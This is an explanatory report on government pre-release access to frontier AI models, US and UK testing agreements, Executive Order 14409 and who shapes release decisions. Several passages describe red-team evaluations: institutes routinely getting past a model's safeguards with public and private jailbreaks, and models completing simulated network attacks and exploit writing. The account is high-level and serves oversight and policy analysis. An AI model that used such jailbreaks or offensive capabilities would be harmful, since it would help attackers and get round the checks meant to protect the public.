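# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and the state's part in release decisions

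## Access to a model and a say in its release

Pre-release access means that an AI developer lets a government agency use or test a model before offering it more widely. Agencies mainly want to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before attackers have the same tool, but they also want to know what the model can do. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is not a regulator.

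Access to a model is distinct from a say in its release decision, which is the choice of whether, when, where and to whom to make the model available, and with which safeguards. American developers used to make that choice themselves, but during 2026 the US government began taking part through requests and, in June, an order. Access and influence are easy to confuse because both happen in the weeks around a launch and can involve offices in the same department. The Commerce Department, for example, houses both CAISI and the bureau that issued the June order.

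### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

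The restriction was due to the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (the programs that use them). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The increase is large, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, notes that the trial ran without the browser's process sandbox and other outer defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs.

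These are also Anthropic's figures about its own product. Separate tests by UK AISI partly supported its claim. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, UK AISI found the model stronger than anything previously available but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably.

Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They worry that attackers could gain the advantage before then if developers release models carelessly. At the time of the announcement, over 99% of the flaws the team had found were still unpatched. A limited release gives defenders a head start, but somebody has to decide which defenders get it and how long it lasts. In April, Anthropic, a private company, made those decisions. It was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

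### What an agency has when it has access

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers set the weights by training, first on huge amounts of general data and then in a second round that shapes the model for use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, or "snapshots" in Anthropic's vocabulary.

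Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some come from training, which teaches the model to refuse. Others are separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and can block them. Developers can leave safeguards off, and they do so for testing. Anthropic, for example, kept a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview that had none. For its partners, the company monitored cyber requests automatically but did not block them, since a filter that stopped exploit-writing would also stop much of the defensive work. Two months later, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had additional safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners.

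"The government tested the model" is therefore a rather vague statement. A test of the safeguarded version measures what a customer could do with it, while a test of the helpful-only version measures what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. The date of the checkpoint also matters. Anthropic ran most of its own published tests on the final snapshot of Mythos Preview, but outside testers measured its cyber skills on an early one. Results from an early checkpoint, whether worrying or reassuring, may no longer apply by launch day.

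An agency usually reaches a model through an interface, sending requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs and getting answers back. Some Glasswing partners, for example, reached Mythos Preview through Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that it was available there. The researcher Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for it: the developer can set rules of use, watch what users do and cut them off.

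An agency that holds the weights escapes all three controls. It can run the model on secret material, on its own machines and disconnected from the internet, without the developer learning what it asked. It can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards, and keep the weights even after its relationship with the developer breaks down. An agency that uses an interface instead may reveal to a private company which government systems it is worried about.

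Which version of a model an agency gets is independent of how the agency accesses it. For example, an agency may use a checkpoint without safeguards through an interface, or hold the weights of the finished product.

### Release is several decisions

A developer releases a model in stages, each giving more people access, and a government can intervene at any of them. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. It had never before held such a review ahead of wide internal use. Trusted partners got access next, some of them several weeks before the April announcement, and would pay for use once up to $100 million of free credit ran out. The public got no access until Fable 5 in June, and by October Anthropic was sorting security professionals into three tiers of access. Even Anthropic's own safety policy, the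 Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back.

The furthest step is to publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers take very different amounts of time to do so, if they do so at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts 264 days between when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and when it published the largest weights. China's DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on the day it announced the model. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, offered Kimi K3 online at once in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. It advised running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who could download it could not use it.

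*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that publishing a model's weights is the one step nobody can undo. A developer can close an online account, and a government can order it to, but neither can recall copies that other people have downloaded. A state that wants a say over open weights therefore needs it before publication, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, the state can wait until after release to decide whether to intervene.

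### Five degrees of involvement

The state can be involved in a release by accessing the model, assessing it, making a request, selecting customers or issuing an order. An invented example shows how these differ. A developer called Larkfield has a model, Heron, that is good at finding software flaws. Larkfield plans to release Heron to twenty companies on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April.

With *access* alone, Larkfield gives a cyber-defence agency an account on 1 February, and the agency's staff spend the month using Heron to examine the tax office's software. They offer no opinion about the launch, and Larkfield doesn't ask for one.

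*Assessment* adds a judgement. A government institute tests Heron on five simulated company networks and reports to Larkfield that Heron broke into three. Larkfield may tighten its filters, postpone the release or do nothing, because the result doesn't oblige it to act.

An official makes a *request* by phoning Larkfield on 20 March and asking it to delay the public launch for three weeks. No law requires Larkfield to comply, so it can refuse, although it will probably consider its government contracts first.

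In the *selection of customers*, officials remove four companies from the list of twenty and add two electricity suppliers. This may have no more legal basis than the phone call. But here the officials make part of the decision themselves, whereas the caller only wanted Larkfield to reconsider its own.

An *order* is an instruction that Larkfield must legally follow, such as a demand to cut off all foreign users by Friday, made under a statute that penalizes disobedience. If Larkfield disagrees, it can comply and challenge the order in court.

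Real events are harder to classify. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the newest American models, which would mean the government was selecting customers. The report, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two unnamed people for this claim. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not grant approval for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for changes to a customer list and the companies made them.

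### Why access makes a veto easier

Access alone does not let a government stop a launch. The agency's account on Heron, or even its own copy of the weights, gives it no control over Larkfield's servers or the company's right to sell the model. UK AISI, for example, has tested leading American models for years, but in autumn 2026 the US government decided whether it could keep doing so before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the institute regained early access after a period in which US policy had required White House approval first. The British minister responsible conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology can't be sure such access will last.

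Access can make it easier for officials to use a veto that rests on some other power. Officials who have had Heron since February know that it exists, what it can do and when it goes on sale. They can object before any customer depends on it, when a delay still seems to do little harm, and they can cite their own findings. Without early access, they would have to rely on the developer's word or on a tip. A tip from another company apparently set off the June order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

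A scheduled testing period also gives developers a reason to delay release if the tests are unfinished. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), led to a voluntary scheme with a testing window of up to 30 days. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The Brennan Center asked what happens if the 30 days end before the testers have finished, or while they still disagree with the developer, and could find no answer. Developers can apparently go ahead, but they know that they may face legal and financial retaliation if they do. Where developers wait for approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing, which is what Conner (2026) calls the current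 American system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

Access may also have the opposite effect and make a government less likely to seek a delay. An agency that has already used early access to repair the tax office's software has less reason to ask for more time, and officials who have used a model for a month may find it less alarming than its announcement. Which effect is stronger will depend a good deal on what officials are free to do with what they learn.

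### What would bind the government

A binding constraint is a rule on the government that someone outside the government, such as a court, a legislature or an independent tribunal, can enforce. "Government" here means the executive, which includes the president or ministers and the agencies under them. A White House official's assurance that it does not approve releases is not a binding constraint, because nobody can enforce it in court. A voluntary framework that officials can rewrite on their own doesn't qualify either.

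Six tests help show how much a given procedure constrains the state. They offer a way to compare arrangements that otherwise have little in common, but they come from no statute, and others might reasonably weight them differently. They also leave open whether the state should have a veto, since a government could pass all six and still block models frequently.

1. *Is there a published criterion?* Developers should be able to read beforehand which models the procedure covers and what finding would justify a delay. The American review framework fails here. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read it are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.
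2. *Is there a deadline after which release may proceed?* The government's silence has to count as consent. A 30-day window with no stated consequence on day 31 is only half a deadline.
3. *Must the government give written reasons?* A developer can't contest a decision that nobody has explained. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from a libertarian think tank, complains that the US executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without publishing its reasoning. Where the reasons would reveal an unrepaired flaw, the government could give them to the developer and a cleared judge alone.
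4. *Is the decider separate from the agencies that use the model?* An agency that is busy finding flaws with Heron benefits from each extra week in which few others have it. It may judge the risk of release quite honestly and still be the wrong body to rule on it.
5. *Can the developer appeal to an independent body?* That body needs the power to overturn the decision, and it needs to be quick. A victory after eight months is worth little if three competitors have released similar models in the meantime.
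6. *Does the executive report to the legislature?* The report has to include requests as well as orders. An order leaves a document that a court can examine, but a phone call may leave nothing, and a developer that wants to stay on good terms with officials won't be the one to publicise it.

Each of these has a drawback, and the deadline's is probably the most serious. When outside testers tried the early snapshot of Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its performance was still improving when it reached their token limit, so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound. Testers with another month might have found more. A firm deadline means that some models will be released before anyone has measured the worst they can do. But officials could block any model by never finishing an open-ended review.

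## Testing agreements between developers and government institutes

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. The texts of the American agreements don't appear to be public, so the best guide to how they work is the institutes' own detailed report on one test (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In October 2024 the two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, had a short period to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

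### One test from start to finish

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for access to "major new models" before and after release. The announcement does not specify what counts as major, who starts each test or whether a developer can withhold a particular model.

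For the October test, Anthropic supplied a pre-release version with at least some of its safeguards. The testers apparently accessed it through an interface, and nothing in the institutes' account suggests that they had the weights.

Staff began with trial runs on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for problems that made the model seem weaker than it was. A capable model can fail for trivial reasons, such as a badly worded instruction or missing software. Staff then adjusted the instructions and the software around the model, ran the full set of tests and wrote up the findings.

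For hacking and programming tasks, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of giving one answer. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model solved the task or reached its limit. Where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the testers measured Pass@N, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in N attempts, because an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success.

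The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same tests on its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The new model solved 13 of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, and the best of the older models solved 14. With so few challenges, the standard error is about seven percentage points by the institutes' formula, so a difference of one challenge is too small to show which model is better. UK AISI had 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The new model solved 36% of those it calls apprentice level, and the best older model solved 29%.

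The model did better at AI development. US AISI asked it to improve other machine-learning models, on a scale where 100% is the best result humans had achieved. It averaged 57%, against 48% for the best older model. In the British tests, it scored 66% on software engineering and 47% on general reasoning, against 64% and 35% for the next-best model.

US AISI got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse.

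Anthropic received the initial findings before the launch and released the model on 22 October. The institutes had not asked it to do otherwise. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release", partly because they had tested only a few kinds of risk and a later version might behave differently. The results became public on 19 November, four weeks after the launch, except for UK AISI's biology findings, which the institute chose not to publish.

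### From US AISI to CAISI

The Biden administration set up US AISI after Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. President Trump repealed the order but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the institute's main role had hardly changed. CAISI would still test models, sign voluntary agreements with companies and be their main contact in government.

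On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those partnerships as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which clauses had changed.

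In its 2024 announcement, NIST wrote about safety research, ways to reduce risks and feedback to developers in collaboration with the British institute. In its 2026 announcement, it wrote about national security and international competition, and did not mention Britain. Developers now "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing can take place in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

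By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's wording suggests that this total includes tests done after release, so the number of pre-release tests could be much lower. Few of the evaluations are public. NIST lists some on the centre's news page, including two of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which CAISI could test without permission because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

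Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that relies on unnamed people, reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. White House officials also told it to take down the 5 May announcement. NIST (2026) did release an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July, but that is not evidence that CAISI could still publish what it learned about American models before their release.

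By October the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The last claim comes from two unnamed former officials. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

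On paper, the center's duties remain much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is to coordinate other evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. CAISI may well therefore take part in classified tests without leading them, though NIST has not said this explicitly.

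### UK AISI and the 32-step attack

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It describes itself as a research organisation whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That mission does not include approving releases, and UK AISI and its American counterpart both gave the warning about the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results. UK AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years. Its access to models depends on the goodwill of developers and on US policy.

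Its best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". The model has to complete 32 steps and succeeds only if it takes over the whole network. Most cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into one system to find a hidden piece of text, and each challenge tests a skill more or less in isolation. The network attack is much harder because the model has to use what it found in one step several steps later.

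AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated network attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. But the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so an attacker did not need to avoid detection.

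Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that UK AISI later repeated the test with a newer Mythos checkpoint, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The article also reports that the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

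A jump from three successes to six is weak evidence that ability doubled, because each checkpoint made only ten attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely than this calculation suggests, but the improvement behind such a jump can be small. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 96.3% of the time then finishes about 30% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 98.4% of the time finishes about 60%. Small gains in reliability therefore produce large gains in the completion rate on long simulations, and might do the same in a real attack.

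UK AISI also uses repeated tests to estimate how fast models are improving. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute says it can't tell whether their results mark a new, faster trend.

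### Which terms are public

Announcements, institute pages and developers' documents show that tests happen and roughly what they involve. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test of October 2024 and mentions a separate one by the research organisation METR. These sources contain very little about the agreements' legal terms. The table sets out the position for CAISI's agreements.

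| Term | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Before and after release | How early it starts and how long it lasts |
| Version of the model | Often one with reduced or no safeguards | Whether developers must supply one, and whether CAISI ever holds the weights |
| Other agencies | Their evaluators may take part | Which agencies, and what they may keep or pass on |
| Permitted use | Evaluation and research | Whether an agency may also use the model for its own operations |
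| Confidentiality | Nothing | Who may see the findings, and whether the developer can block publication |
| Duration of the agreement | Nothing | When it expires or comes up for renewal |
| Termination | Nothing | Who can end it, with how much notice, and what happens to material already shared |

The gap on permitted use is probably the most important. If a model finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used email program during a classified test, an intelligence officer taking part could report the flaw to the program's maker or keep it for spying. An agreement might specify which of these is allowed, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

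NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is a template for joint research contracts. It takes effect once all parties have signed, and an attached research plan sets out the work. CAISI has signed an agreement of this type with OpenMined, a nonprofit. But NIST called its 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, and there is no public sign that the template governs those or the newer agreements. It is also unclear whether the renegotiated agreements are any more binding than the memoranda were, which affects whether a developer could hold the government to them. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 may answer some of these questions, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

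### How much a short test can find

Critics have doubted from early on that a brief test could find much. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses UK AISI's test of the original version of that model, a few months before the joint test. Anthropic had its own techniques for getting the model to answer instead of refusing, and the post infers from the company's silence that it had not shared them with the institute. Users would have far more time than the testers, and later better techniques, so they could well end up getting dangerous behaviour out of a model that had seemed harmless in the test.

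In the joint test, US AISI gave the upgraded Sonnet multiple-choice questions from biological research, including some about DNA and protein sequences. The model alone did significantly worse than human experts on the sequence questions, but it did better than them once the testers gave it software tools for the work. If the testers had run out of time before adding the tools, they would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

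The institutes largely agree with the critics. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. More time, more money and a wider range of agent designs would have made their conclusions firmer. In their defence, they say that trial runs remove the worst distortions and that they planned to keep testing models after release. The later agreements address part of the complaint, because a tester who receives a model without safeguards doesn't have to spend half the access period getting around refusals. Nobody has disclosed whether the access period has become longer.

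A short test is also more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which proves that it could take over that simulated network. Ten failures would have proved much less, because the model might still have succeeded with another prompt, a larger budget or a newer checkpoint. Short tests can therefore justify alarm more easily than reassurance, which is awkward for officials or developers who want to cite them as a reason to release a model.

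A longer test would not solve every problem. Models can do well on a public test because the questions were in their training data, which is one reason to value UK AISI's private challenges. CAISI has worked with the company Scale AI on a similar solution for chemistry, a set of 600 questions that Scale keeps private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models tested so far answer about half of them correctly. Testing what a model can do also may not show how it behaves when left to work alone. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way. He said there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

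Another worry about voluntary testing is that the developers with the most to hide will take part least. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which the US government crashes into walls itself before publishing the data and setting standards. The comparison is fair on publication, but compulsion might discourage cooperation. Companies currently hand over models without safeguards to a body that can't block their launch. If they thought officials might use the results to delay a release, they would have a reason to share less or to share later. Analysts quoted by the Hindustan Times expected the June executive order to raise this concern. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, which suggests that at least one large developer finds the voluntary arrangement useful, though it may also prefer a civilian tester to a security agency.

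Outsiders could judge these arguments better if they could see the results. The 2024 report included the number of tasks, the scoring rules and a list of weaknesses, so a sceptic could work out that two models' results differed by one hacking challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

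## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a second channel for pre-release access alongside CAISI's agreements and gave the security agencies a leading role in it. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, and much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3, which covers unreleased models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to devise a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers whose models do well on it. The White House says they met the deadline, but it has not published the procedure.

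### What the clauses provide

Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3(a) requires a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Officials must decide how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model", and the order bases that label on cyber ability alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

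Earlier rules mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the usual thresholds as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the previous federal rule and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. A developer can calculate that number before training starts, but can't test a model's hacking skill until the model exists. However, a little extra training can make a model much more capable without taking it over a computing limit, and a capability test can detect that. The order's capability test therefore tracks the danger more closely, but it leaves developers unsure until late whether their model is covered. Secrecy adds to this uncertainty because developers can't run the test themselves, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

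The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model is covered. After describing the benchmark and the threshold, it gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to the choice of threshold. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, takes it to mean that the NSA director also makes the final decision on which models meet the threshold. That may be how it works in practice, but the clause on individual models has developers deal with "the Federal Government" and doesn't specify an office.

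Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the trusted partners that get it early. The partners are meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the text gives no explicit criterion for choosing them beyond that purpose.

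The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves their content to the framework. The requirement on use could settle whether an agency may use a model in its own operations, which the public terms of CAISI's agreements leave open. Section 5(c) says the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

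Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later. Whatever its force in court, the disclaimer in section 3(c) therefore limits what officials can do under section 3 but doesn't commit the government to staying out of releases. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the order sound milder by leaving out the words "in this section", the 30 days and the NSA director's role, and by presenting the benchmark as something companies may use to assess their own models.

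### When the 30 days run

The window covers a period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". It therefore ends when the first outside companies get the model, which can be long before the public does. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to get access.

Much of the reporting is wrong about when the 30 days end. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counts them back from public release, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says only that they run until models are "released".

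Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview on general sale, so a window tied to public release would have had no end date. Under the order's actual wording, the window would have closed before the first partners got access, which for some was several weeks before the April announcement. If the first partner started in mid-March, a full 30-day window would have begun in mid-February, before Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February. A full window can therefore fall while the model is still changing a good deal.

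Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that officials encouraged companies in August to share model versions as close to public release as possible. That is hard to reconcile with giving the government access before any partner, unless the partner stage is very short.

A developer may also skip the partner stage. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at once in June, before the government asked it to start with a small group. The order does not define when its window ends for a launch without a partner stage, though a reasonable official would presumably use the public release date.

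Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in May Trump walked away from a draft that allowed a longer window of 90 days, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory. Ninety days is longer than the gap between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and its release of Fable 5 in June, so a developer working at that pace could have had a second model ready while the first was still waiting. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans around the end of April. Some of them wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and the order as written takes that approach.

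### A model goes through the process

Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, now plans to release the model to twenty companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April. Suppose Larkfield follows the order exactly.

- *11 January.* Larkfield suspects that Heron is a covered model and wants to ask. The order names no office to contact and sets no deadline for a reply.
- *25 January.* Officials tell Larkfield that Heron is over the threshold. They don't have to disclose the score or their reasons, and Larkfield has no right to a second opinion. The text doesn't settle whether it could weaken Heron's hacking skills and apply again.
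- *30 January.* Larkfield opens an account for the government's testers. The order does not specify whether they should get Heron with or without safeguards, or whether they may hold the weights. It is also unclear when the clock starts. It could be the day officials designated Heron, the day the account opened or the day the testers got it to work.
- *12 February.* After further training, Larkfield saves a better checkpoint. No clause settles whether the testers are entitled to it, or to another 30 days.
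- *18 February.* Officials look at the list of twenty companies and object to four. The order calls for collaboration but gives no way to resolve a disagreement.
- *1 March.* The 30 days are up, and the testers want two more weeks. The text has no procedure for an extension, and no rule that Larkfield may go ahead without one. Formally it needs no such rule, because the order gives officials no power to approve anything. Larkfield releases Heron to its partners. Whether the agencies must now close their account or delete what they have copied depends on the framework.
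- *1 April.* Heron goes on general sale, a stage for which the order has no provision. If the testers kept their account, they have had Heron for 61 days. An official who wants to stop the launch will need some other power, or a telephone.

De Mooy thinks the events around GPT-5.6 exposed these gaps in the rules on timing. She proposes that every review end by a fixed date, with release as the default. Each review would reach one of five outcomes, with written reasons: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. In the order's defence, presidents often leave such details to agencies, and the three departments may well have filled most of these gaps during their 60 days of work. Outsiders can't tell because they haven't seen the document that contains the details.

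### What is in the framework

The framework is apparently seven pages long. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's account of a court case, gives the framework's title as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and its date as 31 July 2026, one day before the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

On 4 August, White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, but she wasn't sure whether they saw a finished text or another draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that Google also attended. Some participants told Mitchell that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, while others thought this natural for a document that will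 change with the technology.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to Axios. They said the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

This differs from the order, which has a single test of cyber ability. "National security risk" could cover biological weapons or much else. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so a model could stop being covered because a competitor released a better one, even though the older model could still break into the same networks. The classified benchmark may define both terms precisely, and Axios's sources may not have seen it.

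The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is a bigger departure from the order, which makes no such exception. The framework reportedly also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Early access would be particularly useful for these models because nobody can recall published weights. The exclusion matters less while the strongest American models are closed, and Mitchell reports that officials may add open models later. Until then, a developer could apparently avoid review by publishing its model's weights, an incentive at odds with the policy's security purpose.

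The reported security rules are stricter. Only a limited number of employees could use a model during the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and detailed logs would record who had access to it. Axios doesn't report whether that environment would belong to the government or the developer. If it belongs to the government, agencies would hold the weights, and developers would lose the control that an interface gives them. If it belongs to the developer, the rule may just describe good practice. The review would involve officials from several parts of the administration instead of a single office, which may bring in more expertise but would make it harder to tell who was responsible for a delay.

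### The dispute over secrecy

Under the order, the benchmark is classified but the framework is not. When Axios asked about this on 3 August, a White House official said the administration would not broadcast things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. By the next day it was clear that only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

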